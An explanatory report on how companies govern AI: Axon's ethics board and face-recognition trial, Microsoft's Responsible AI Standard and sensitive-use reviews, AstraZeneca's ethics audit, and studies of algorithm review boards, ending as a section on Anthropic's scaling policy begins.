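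Smith rejected that charge. He told AP that the drone might save lives and should be part of the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). His argument has some merit, since announcing a concept early lets people object before a product exists, and they did. But Axon had said it would have a working prototype the following year, and Smith's argument doesn't explain why he could not wait for the board.

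Axon paused the project as the resignations became public, but it was also under pressure from protests on social media. The digital rights group EFF (2022), one of whose lawyers had just left the board, also thanked the members of the public who had protested. The resignations and the protests came within the same few days, so it is hard to say which mattered more, though the departure of nine experts with inside knowledge must have made the criticism harder to dismiss.

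Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. By January 2023 it was promoting them again at its TASERCON conference, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, and it later bought a maker of military drones. Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*, reports a $1.2 billion deal that also covers police forces in Canada. Axon promotes the Skydio system as a way to reach emergencies faster.

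### A council with a different job

The board, down to three members, soon disbanded. In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in the United States, and the next month it announced a British branch under the company's vice president for community impact (Axon, 2022).

The council's members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics, which brings it closer than the old board to what the civil rights groups had demanded in 2018. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council gives its views on only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The old board could not examine everything either, but a university centre set most of its agenda and drafted its reports. Axon describes the new council as independent and publishes the council's year-end report on the company website.

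### Face recognition returns

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced the first trial of face recognition on Axon's body cameras. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras on duty in "Silent Mode", so they received no alerts, and trained officers checked possible matches later (Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025)).

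Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial early field research, not a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate, the rules for overseeing it were clearer, and police already used it elsewhere. He wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research since 2019 and was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but he did not say what the council had advised.

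The trial met few of the old board's conditions. Axon told AP that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people than for others (AP, carried by Sentinel Colorado). Friedman responded that Axon should publish its evaluations and that elected legislators should take part in a decision that the police and their supplier had made between themselves. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the plan in September without objecting. But Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement, and the police maintained that they had to submit the assessment but did not have to wait for a reply (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*).

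The watch list was also broader than anything the board had considered. In 2019 the board discussed a small "most wanted" list. Edmonton's list had 724 people with warrants for serious crimes and another 6,341 whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk. Smith's new principles let each police force choose whom to include.

Axon can fairly reply that laboratory tests don't show how a camera performs on a winter street, and that silent mode kept officers from acting on a wrong match. Friedman called a pilot "a great idea" but objected to the lack of transparency. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* named the algorithm's supplier, which Axon had declined to do, and reported that a fault had stopped all matching for a week. The police had not yet issued their own report on the trial.

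Axon's hardware is becoming better suited to scanning faces. In 2019 the board noted that camera batteries would not last if they did this throughout a shift. Axon (2026) announced a camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, though Smith's example of its use was reading a licence or document.

### Publicity and resignation as a source of power

One argument for outside boards without a veto is that a company appoints them to gain credibility, which members can take away by objecting publicly or resigning. A company that expects this should listen to the board before its members do either. On this view, a formal veto matters less than having well-known members with inside knowledge and little to lose.

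A year of deliberation and an 8–4 vote had not led Axon to pause its drone project, but the company did so within days of the resignations. The resignations were more damaging because the members' access let them describe exactly which promise Axon had broken. They could do this only because Axon had announced the drone. If the company had kept developing it in private, non-disclosure agreements would have restricted what they could say, although Axon had agreed to let them publish a report on their decision.

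The threat of resignation was much less effective. Members pleaded with Axon before the announcement, but Smith went ahead, so either he did not expect them to resign or he thought the plan was worth losing them. Resignation also works only once. When Axon returned to face recognition, Friedman was criticising it through the press and had no right to see the test results he was asking for.

Ordinary persuasion may have achieved more than either threat. The resigning members credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support legislation on licence-plate readers. They had an interest in showing that their four years were useful, but they were denouncing Axon at the time and had no reason to flatter it. The board attributed its influence to timing, since a design is easier to change before engineers have built much of it.

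The members could have avoided the break in June 2022 without having a veto. They had accepted that Axon might run the drone pilot against their advice, and had drawn up safeguards partly for that reason. A contract requiring Axon to wait a fixed period for the board's advice, and to publish that advice with any announcement, would have addressed the complaint about consultation and left the decision to Smith. It would have been less effective on face recognition, because Axon could still have let the contract expire and appointed a different council.

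## Microsoft: a company-wide standard and reviews of sensitive uses

In 2018, the year Axon appointed its ethics board, Microsoft declined a California police department's request for real-time face recognition in body cameras. Axon's board gave much the same advice a year later. Microsoft had no outside board and reached its decision through a committee of employees. It has since made that committee's procedure part of a company-wide system, alongside a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard, which applies to every AI system Microsoft builds.

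### From the board of directors to the product teams

Microsoft's board committee for environmental, social and public policy matters receives regular reports on AI and gives guidance. Below it is the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council. Its other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), each of them is accountable for how their own group follows the company's AI rules.

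Each vice president has a division lead who runs the process day to day. Division leads work with "champions", employees in product and sales teams who notice possible problems and help colleagues through the required steps.

The Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019 and led by Natasha Crampton, is Microsoft's central staff for AI governance. It has four jobs: writing company-wide rules, preparing employees and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive cases, and helping to shape laws and standards. The last two can conflict because the people who judge whether a product is acceptable also work on what Microsoft tells governments about regulating such products.

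Aether, the research committee, is separate from this hierarchy. Smith and the computer scientist Eric Horvitz founded it in 2016, and it began work the following year. It ran the reviews of sensitive cases until the Office of Responsible AI took them over, and it now advises senior leaders on new problems. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, the committee's experts studied early versions of GPT-4 and of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and advised the product teams months before general release.

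The accountable vice presidents control budgets and engineers, so they can get a problem fixed if they take it seriously. Champions are in a weaker position because they work inside the teams whose products they may have to question. Employees who would rather not raise a concern within their own team can use Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel, and the company recently revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

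### A standard with numbered requirements

Microsoft issued the first version of the Standard internally in 2019 and tested it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. According to Microsoft (2021), the teams liked its examples of what could go wrong but struggled with its open-ended questions. They wanted concrete requirements and templates.

The second version gave them numbered requirements, and Microsoft (2022) released it publicly. A team must complete an impact assessment early, usually while still deciding what the product is for. Designated reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must then update it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. Google's current reviews concentrate on launch, whereas Microsoft's first approval comes early enough to cancel a project before much has been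 spent on it.

The rules on fairness show how detailed the Standard is. A team building a speech recogniser, for example, would go through roughly these steps:

1. Identify groups of people whom the product might serve worse, including combinations such as older women with a particular accent.
2. Check whether the training data includes enough of those people, and collect more if it doesn't.
3. Set a minimum level of performance for every group and a maximum gap between groups.
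4. Test the system against those targets and rework the design where it falls short.
5. Record any remaining gap that has a justifiable cause, such as background noise, and tell customers about it.

The team chooses the targets, so their strictness depends on the team's ambition and on how hard the reviewers push. Missing a target doesn't automatically stop a release. For instance, if people cannot oversee a system as well as the team had planned, the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the problem until it can solve it. One argument for this flexibility is that a team would have a strong reason to set easy targets if missing one would block its product. But the flexibility leaves the release decision to people inside the company, and the Standard gives outsiders no right to see the plan.

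Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, organised around the four functions of NIST's framework. It later issued guidance on systems that remember their users or operate a computer for them. By 2026 the rules had accumulated in several places, and Microsoft redesigned the Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company compared the new design with more than 100 existing and proposed laws.

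Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Developer Chapter and a Deployer Chapter. The Developer Chapter has separate requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. Some requirements always apply, and others apply only in certain situations, such as when a system can act on its own. One new set, for emotionally sensitive conversations, requires teams to limit humanlike behaviour and discourage emotional entanglement, with extra protection for young people.

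The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application for its employees, on its websites or in its products. Microsoft can't retrain such an application and may know little about how the supplier built it, so the team begins with the supplier's documentation and checks what the application can do and where it fails. It then assesses the risks of its intended use, gives someone the ability to override or halt the system, monitors it after launch, and tells users about its limits. When employees use Microsoft's own Copilot, the Developer Chapter applies instead.

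Microsoft can change these rules without anyone else's consent, and it plans to update the requirements regularly. The full 2022 text is public, but the 2026 report only outlines the version that replaced it, so readers of the report cannot tell whether, for example, reviewers must still approve an impact assessment before development begins.

### Rules for the most capable models

Microsoft has a separate policy for frontier models, which the redesigned Standard incorporates. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a new model's first release. Microsoft and 15 other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025.

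Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three dangerous abilities that the framework tracks: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with highly destructive cyberattacks, and carrying out expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may release a low- or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards. A high- or critical-risk model needs further review and stronger protections before release. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently.

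That promise is stronger than any in the general Standard's rules on missed targets, though Microsoft itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In early 2026, Microsoft updated the framework to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, and said its operational policy had not changed.

### How a Sensitive Uses review works

The Standard cannot anticipate every product or customer, so Microsoft also reviews individual cases. In 2017 an Aether working group proposed three triggers, and they have hardly changed since. A case needs a Sensitive Uses review if foreseeable use or misuse of the AI could:

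- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as their immigration status or their access to credit, housing, work or healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds might restrict the right to assemble

A product with a harmless purpose may still need a review, because misuse counts. But all three triggers concern harm to identifiable people, so they are less suited to harm spread thinly across a whole society, such as a gradual loss of trust in photographs.

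The review starts when an employee submits a case. This may be someone on a product team who has answered the screening questions in an impact assessment, or a salesperson who recognises a trigger in a customer's request. A champion and the Office of Responsible AI then gather the facts and look for earlier decisions on similar cases. If a precedent settles the matter, the team receives guidance based on it. Otherwise the case goes to specialists.

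In the early years, those specialists were Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. The group could pass a case to the full committee, and senior leadership made the final decision on novel cases with a large impact. Today a permanent team in the Office of Responsible AI handles the cases. It includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security experts, and can call on a wider panel of experts in areas such as human rights and privacy.

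The reviewers can let a project proceed, attach conditions, narrow its scope or advise against it. Under the Standard, teams must follow any extra requirements a review adds, so the reviewers have more power than Axon's board did. Their decisions can also become general rules. Microsoft keeps a separate list of Restricted Uses, with limits already fixed. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, for example, Microsoft added matching restrictions to its internal rules.

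Review conditions can change a product considerably. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report, and its reviewers worried that it might mention something the radiologist had not found. The product team left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. More than 100 radiologists then tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. That figure is better evidence of usefulness than of safety, because a busy doctor may accept a draft that contains a mistake.

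### Three requests from a police agency

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one case from start to finish. A law enforcement agency wanted a face recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses. The champion assessed them with the Office of Responsible AI, the account team and the customer, and then sent them to Aether's working group.

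The group decided on each purpose separately. It rejected the use in traffic stops as premature, for reasons much like those of Axon's board. Roadside conditions are hard to control, and a false match, which is more likely for women and members of minorities, could lead to a wrongful arrest. The group thought neither the technology nor the arrangements around it were mature enough to limit the damage from the system's mistakes.

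For the two prison uses, the group allowed a small trial, or proof of concept, on several conditions. People had to keep control of the system, and the agency had to train the staff who used it. Microsoft and the agency would report to each other on how it worked, and the agency had to return to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

The distinction makes technical sense, because prison staff can control the lighting and cameras and already know who should be inside. It is less satisfying as a judgement about rights, because prisoners can hardly refuse a scan and Microsoft's account doesn't discuss their position.

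Microsoft doesn't name the agency, but the traffic-stop request closely resembles the 2018 California case. If they are the same case, Microsoft has given two accounts of how it ended. In 2021 it wrote that it had turned the deal down, but on the training page it wrote that it had explained its concerns and the customer had decided not to pursue the traffic stops. In either account, Microsoft gave up revenue before any law or public campaign required it to. In 2020 Smith said that the company did not sell face recognition to US police departments and would not do so until a national law grounded in human rights governed the technology.

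### What the figures leave out

According to Microsoft's 2026 report, employees have submitted over 1,900 cases for Sensitive Uses review since 2019. Almost a quarter of them, more than 450, came between July 2025 and June 2026, a rate of about 38 a month. In the programme's first year and a half, Microsoft processed just over 200 cases, or about 11 a month.

Part of the increase comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They account for more than 30% of the recent cases. Microsoft also seems to interpret the triggers more broadly than before. It sent Copilot Cowork, an agent that writes emails and arranges meetings, for review because it can take actions. A misdirected email can do harm, but it doesn't obviously threaten anyone's legal status, safety or human rights.

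Microsoft also reviews generative AI products and features before release, and it handled nearly 2,500 of these reviews in the same year. That is about ten every working day, too many to discuss each at length. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software assigns requirements that match the level of risk. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process, which matter because one wrong answer could leave a risky product with too few requirements. These reviews probably overlap with the sensitive-use cases, many of which involve generative AI.

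The 2026 report does not give the number of cases Microsoft refused or approved only after changes. Without those numbers, the 1,900 submissions show how much work the reviewers had, but not how much influence.

A low refusal rate wouldn't prove that the reviews were weak, because teams may drop bad ideas early or agree to changes before a reviewer refuses. Refusals would also be awkward to count. The police agency's request produced one refusal and two conditional approvals, and the records might show that the customer withdrew part of it. But Microsoft could publish separate totals for each outcome without naming customers. It evidently keeps good records, because the same report breaks down a year of AI security cases to a tenth of a percentage point, including the 28% that were found not to be vulnerabilities.

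For now, outsiders have to judge the reviews by the examples Microsoft selects. The company has said more than once that it declined some projects, and it usually cites the California case. The reviews described at length in its 2025 and 2026 reports, including those of Smart Impression, Copilot Cowork and the medical assistant Copilot Health, all ended in a release. These cases are good evidence that reviewers improve products, but not that they still turn any down.

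### The ethics team that Microsoft dismissed

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dismissed its entire Ethics and Society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven. It was separate from the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules. The team helped designers and engineers work out what those rules meant for a particular product, which the pilot groups had reported finding difficult with the first version of the Standard.

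Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, in which a vice president told the team that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott was also one of the two leaders of the Responsible AI Council. An executive can want both speed and safety, but when the two goals conflict, neither of the council's leaders is free of commercial responsibility.

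The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written descriptions, could damage artists' livelihoods by imitating their work. It suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product in some countries without blocking such prompts. Microsoft replied that it had changed the product in response to the team's concerns.

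Microsoft said at the time that it was spending more on responsible AI overall. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported in May that Crampton had announced further hiring. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company's responsible AI community grew from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023. These figures suggest that Microsoft did not abandon the programme. They don't show that anyone took over the dismissed team's work, and the community includes champions who work in product or sales teams.

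The Standard and the Sensitive Uses reviews stayed in force throughout the job cuts, so having a written procedure did protect the programme. But an impact assessment depends on someone recognising what might go wrong, and Microsoft dismissed people with years of practice at this just as it was adding generative AI to its main products.

### Surveillance by an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud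 storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

The company had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology, after months of employee protests. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In September Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers.

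Recording a whole population's calls plainly meets the human rights trigger. But a Sensitive Uses review starts only when someone at Microsoft knows what a customer intends to do. When Microsoft builds a system to order, its employees learn the purpose, and such projects made up nearly 30% of the latest year's cases. A customer that rents storage and standard AI services can build the rest itself, so Microsoft may not learn the purpose. Storage may not count as AI under the Standard. The 2026 report doesn't mention the episode, so it is unclear whether anyone ever submitted this work for review.

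Microsoft already asks some customers how they plan to use its services. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes the limits on a service that creates synthetic voices. Customers must apply for access and explain their intended use, and technical checks help ensure that the person whose voice they copy takes part. Extending such conditions to ordinary cloud storage would be costly and intrusive, and an intelligence agency could lie about its plans. The case for asking customers about their intended use is much stronger for standard AI services sold to armed forces and police.

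Microsoft's terms already banned this use, so the company could cut off the services within weeks of learning about it. Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful government purpose, which would make a similar withdrawal much harder to justify. Microsoft's internal procedures had not uncovered the surveillance, however, and the company acted only after journalists published what their sources knew.

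## AstraZeneca: governance in a company that uses AI

Most organisations buy or adapt AI and will never train a frontier model. They usually know what they want a system for but not how the supplier built it, whereas Microsoft, as a supplier, could not see what an Israeli military unit was doing on its servers. Few of these organisations publish much about how they govern AI.

Two Oxford researchers, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, observed the AI governance programme of AstraZeneca, a drug maker based in Cambridge, England, between 2020 and 2022. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes an audit of the company's AI governance in late 2021, and *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) covers the wider programme. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship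 that Oxford administered, and three of the second paper's five co-authors worked in the company's research data office. These ties gave the researchers some reason to favour AstraZeneca, but both papers are more open about its difficulties than most company reports.

AstraZeneca had about 76,000 employees at the time. It used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and pick out the most urgent reports of side effects. It built some of these systems itself, bought some and developed others with partners.

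### Turning principles into rules

AstraZeneca's board published its principles in November 2020. The principles are that data and AI systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The sustainability team led the drafting, which took more than six months and involved executives, developers, heads of business areas and outside academics.

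The company then wrote a compliance document that restated each principle as something staff could act on. Under fairness, AstraZeneca said it would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". Under transparency, every business area had to be open about its use of AI and each system's strengths and limitations. These statements are only slightly easier to check than the word "fair". An auditor can ask a team what it did to find inclusive data, but could hardly say that a team that tried and failed had broken the rule.

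Staff could find more practical help in the Responsible AI Playbook, an online guide to developing, testing and deploying AI that also summarises the regulations for different uses. An internal consultancy advised project teams, monitored how they governed their projects, and trained staff.

### What counted as AI

AstraZeneca had to decide whether a project counted as AI before it could apply its AI governance to it, and it spent "countless meetings" on that question. The internal audit department wanted a broad definition so that no risk went unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians objected that a broad definition would add needless procedures to well-established methods. One manager insisted that the team did no AI, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics.

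AstraZeneca set the scope of its rules by describing what a system does instead of defining AI. The Playbook lists capabilities, such as imitating a cognitive task, and gives examples of what the rules do and don't cover. They don't cover a t-test (a routine check of whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance) that a researcher runs during data analysis. They do cover an automated statistical test that informs decisions affecting people, such as how to divide patients between the arms of a clinical trial, even though the mathematics could be the same. This distinction is sensible because the harm to a patient doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is.

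Examples help an employee classify one project, but they don't produce a full list of the company's AI systems. AstraZeneca had no such list when the auditors arrived.

AstraZeneca rates each system covered by its rules as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on the kinds of risk the system poses to people and to the company, and on how far it makes decisions without human judgement. Higher ratings bring more oversight, and a central committee, the AI resolution board, reviews high-risk uses. Mökander and Floridi describe the board's task but not its powers, so it is unclear whether the board could forbid a use or only advise on it.

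### Central guidance and local decisions

AstraZeneca allowed each business area to design its own AI governance, provided it followed the published principles. About four full-time employees coordinated the work across the company in 2020 and 2021. Olawale Alimi of the data office told Dataconomy (2022) that the company set guardrails and let each area decide what to put in place, "with some level of oversight" from the centre.

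The areas had different ideas of risk. Researchers often work with patients or their data, so they thought first of harm to patients. Sales and marketing staff, who mostly use AI as a tool, thought of financial or contractual problems. Two areas could therefore give similar systems different risk ratings, which determine how much scrutiny each system receives.

The two papers differ on how to deal with this. Mökander and Floridi would use the same legal compliance checks everywhere and adapt the broader questions about risk to each business area. Mökander and colleagues, writing six months later, point out that laws vary between countries and sectors, so it is not always practical to audit a multinational against one set of legal rules. They recommend the same kind of risk audit for every area, in which managers explain and justify their own arrangements. The second proposal seems more workable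 for a company of AstraZeneca's size, though it depends on auditors being willing to reject a poor justification.

AstraZeneca built on its existing procedures wherever possible. Drug companies have long had rules for sensitive data, quality and product safety, and employees tend to ignore a new policy that seems to repeat an old one. Mökander and colleagues therefore advise companies to add ethical requirements to their existing software development and purchasing processes instead of creating separate ones.

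AstraZeneca's chief data officer, Brian Dummann, said in CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025) that AI governance is now part of the company's data governance. Data offices in the business units follow standards from a central office, and business leaders choose their own AI projects. In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025), he described a plan to replace separate privacy, security and AI assessments with a single one that would show where a project needs further review. A group of technology, legal and compliance staff is trying to cut review times from weeks or months to hours or days.

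One form is less work than three, and employees are more likely to fill it in properly. But a mistake on it could now keep a project from reaching any of the privacy, security and AI specialists. Dummann was speaking to a marketing director from a software company, who did not ask how often the new process had stopped anything.

### The 2021 audit

In the last quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca's internal audit department brought in a large professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name, to conduct an ethics-based audit. The firm compared AstraZeneca's practices with the company's own published principles, not with the law. In the first part of the audit, the auditors examined the company's overall structures and procedures for governing AI. In the second, they looked closely at selected projects that developed or used AI.

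The auditors interviewed managers and developers and read samples of their documents. They asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than using a yes-or-no checklist. The interviews were most useful when the auditors and AstraZeneca's experts argued about how to measure qualities like fairness. But the auditors did not inspect code or datasets, or test any system's outputs. One employee complained that they discussed only assumptions and paperwork, adding, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

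The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of staff time, roughly a year's work for one person, on top of the auditor's fee. Mökander and Floridi compare this with the European Commission's estimate that certifying a system under its proposed AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000. That estimate was for a single system, whereas AstraZeneca's audit covered a whole company's procedures.

Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months, sat in on its weekly meetings and interviewed 18 people. They report what the audit taught them about governance, but not the auditor's verdict on AstraZeneca. Three of their observations show how far the programme still had to go:

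- Some parts of the company did not know that the compliance document existed, a year after the board had published the principles.
- Without a list of AI systems, the auditors relied on the business areas to identify and select projects for close examination. A team with something to hide, or one that did not think of its work as AI, could easily have escaped attention.
- Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained the systems they sold to the company.

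The audit also had an effect before it began. Managers started discussing the principles with their teams, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show the auditors. Some employees worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. Even so, scheduling an external audit seems to have prompted action that a document on the company's internal website had not.

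An audit of this kind can confirm that a company has procedures and that the sampled teams follow them, but not that the AI works well or treats patients fairly, as Mökander and Floridi acknowledge. Their study has a similar limit, because they recorded the difficulties of auditing but did not measure whether any system changed as a result.

AstraZeneca's audit was fairly typical in what it left out. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a study based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that AI ethics audits tend to lack external reporting, measures of success and strong involvement of the people affected. AstraZeneca commissioned its audit for its own decision-makers, so outsiders know that an independent firm examined the company but not what the firm concluded.

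### Review boards in other organisations

There is less evidence from other organisations, but it supports much the same conclusions. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023. Five worked in technology, four in health, three in finance and five in other fields. Most had technical jobs, and the researchers found some of them through a conference on fairness in computing, so the interviewees probably cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

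Eight of the 17 worked in organisations with an algorithm review board, an internal committee that examines algorithms before or during use. The boards differed widely:

| Sector | Members | What the board reviewed | Power over a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in more depth where risk was higher | Approval by consensus |
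| Health | One-third leaders, such as a lead data scientist or director | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | Co-chairs decided |
| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical work | Documentation | Unanimous decision |
| Health | Clinicians | Projects whose developers asked for a review | None |
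| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical expert | Documentation | None |
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Depended on risk | None |

Five of the eight boards could stop a project, and all five were in finance or health. Banks and hospitals were already used to committees that approve risky decisions, which probably made it easier to give a new board real authority. The members of five boards were volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get their contributions on time because their main jobs came first.

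When asked what made governance succeed, ten interviewees mentioned fitting it into existing bodies or methods, and six mentioned support from leaders. The most common obstacle, which 13 raised, was the tension between responsible AI and profit. Six said responsibility was hard to enforce. Hadley and colleagues found this problem especially where a board could not stop a project.

These are opinions about effectiveness, and the boards had little evidence for them. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or problems caught before release, but nobody could say what number would mean success. One finance organisation measured success by the absence of public failures, which could also be due to luck.

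AstraZeneca's experience supports the emphasis on existing procedures and senior backing. The company also had trouble making staff aware of the rules and measuring results. Several people interviewed by Hadley and colleagues considered institutional review boards, the committees that protect human subjects in research, inadequate for AI. These boards cover only research, often exempt data projects and don't monitor a system after release. A drug company that reuses existing procedures therefore can't rely only on the committees that review the ethics of its clinical trials.

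AstraZeneca's resolution board differed most clearly from the finance and health boards in coverage. It reviewed only high-risk uses and depended on business areas to recognise them. Both finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed everything, which avoids that dependence but requires the organisation to know what AI it has. Reviewing everything can also be slow. A finance interviewee said low-risk approvals could be almost instant and complex ones took up to a month, while a health interviewee said approval could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic health records. A company that wants answers in hours or days, as AstraZeneca now does, has to decide which cases can safely skip the longer review.

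It is harder to establish how common such arrangements are among deployers. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which 56% of more than 850 organisations relied exclusively on a chief data officer or a similar role for compliance with responsible AI. That figure doesn't measure how many organisations had a policy or a committee, and it predates the rapid spread of generative AI in offices, so it is a poor guide to 2026. Among the 17 interviewees, 13 reported a policy or written procedure, eight a board and four a named person with authority to approve algorithms, but the sample is much too small and selective to represent deployers in general.

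Relying on one person makes decisions quick, and everyone knows who is responsible. Interviewees also saw a risk that one officer might be overworked, have too narrow a range of knowledge, have a conflict of interest or leave. AstraZeneca's combination of central staff, local data offices and a board for difficult cases avoids most of these problems, but makes it less obvious who has the final say.

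### What a buyer cannot see

During the 2021 audit, auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. Teams that had built their own systems could answer. One employee using a partner's system had asked for the data "without success" and told the auditors to ask the partner.

AstraZeneca's rule about inclusive datasets is hard to apply to a system bought from a supplier, because nobody at the company can tell whether the supplier followed it. This gap could also tempt a manager to avoid difficult internal questions about a project by paying a contractor to do it. Floridi calls this "ethics dumping", and Mökander and Floridi conclude that the same requirements must apply to bought and in-house systems.

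AstraZeneca accepted that aim but found it hard to achieve. In June 2022 Alimi said the company was still working out how suppliers and scientific partners could show that they met its principles: "I wouldn't say we are there yet." The problem has probably grown since then, because Dummann's strategy is to get models and tools from several suppliers, which gives the company more of them to question. The strategy also makes it easier to drop a supplier that refuses to answer.

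Others in the industry expect drug companies to answer for AI they did not build. Novo Nordisk, a Danish competitor, holds itself accountable for systems that third parties develop. IFPMA (2022), the industry's international federation, asks members to describe publicly the data behind an AI system and its limitations, "to the extent possible and where appropriate". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) principles for AI in drug development go further, calling for detailed, traceable and verifiable records of data sources and processing. A company that deploys a supplier's AI can't produce those records if the supplier withholds them.

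Buyers try to close the gap before they sign a contract. They can use a questionnaire to ask a supplier what data the developer used, which groups of people it tested the system on, what errors it found and how it will announce changes. Questionnaires are inexpensive and make suppliers easier to compare, but they rely on suppliers' descriptions of themselves, and a salesperson may fill in the answers. Seven of Hadley and colleagues' 17 interviewees named suppliers and purchasing as a challenge. They complained that suppliers had no standard way of reporting on responsible AI, so buyers have to write their own questions and each supplier has to answer hundreds of slightly different forms.

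A buyer can write the supplier's answers into the contract as binding promises, require notice before the supplier changes the model, and reserve a right to inspect records or end the agreement. Mökander and Floridi recommend making compliance with the buyer's AI policies a condition of purchase and of research partnerships. How much a supplier will agree to depends on the buyer's bargaining power. AstraZeneca can press a start-up that needs its business, but a small clinic buying a standard product from a large technology company will probably have to accept the supplier's terms. Interviewees also said it was unclear who would be legally liable if a supplier's AI caused harm. A contract can divide the cost of that harm between the two companies, but this may not make the patient any safer. Some buyers instead ask for a certificate from an independent auditor, so that they don't have to inspect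 every supplier themselves.

A deployer can test a system on its own data even without the supplier's cooperation. A hospital that buys software for reading scans, for instance, can run it on past cases, compare the results with its radiologists' findings and check whether it misses more disease in some groups of patients than in others. This test measures the errors that would affect patients, though it won't reveal what the supplier trained the system on, and the hospital has to repeat it when the supplier updates the model. Microsoft's rules for AI it buys from others likewise require teams to check where an application fails. AstraZeneca's auditors, who could not see the suppliers' training data, ran no tests of this kind.

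## Anthropic: a policy that ties safeguards to what models can do

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote a rule for deciding whether to build a more capable AI system. This rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework. A hospital can use its own scans to test a system it buys, but only the developer can decide whether to build a more capable one.

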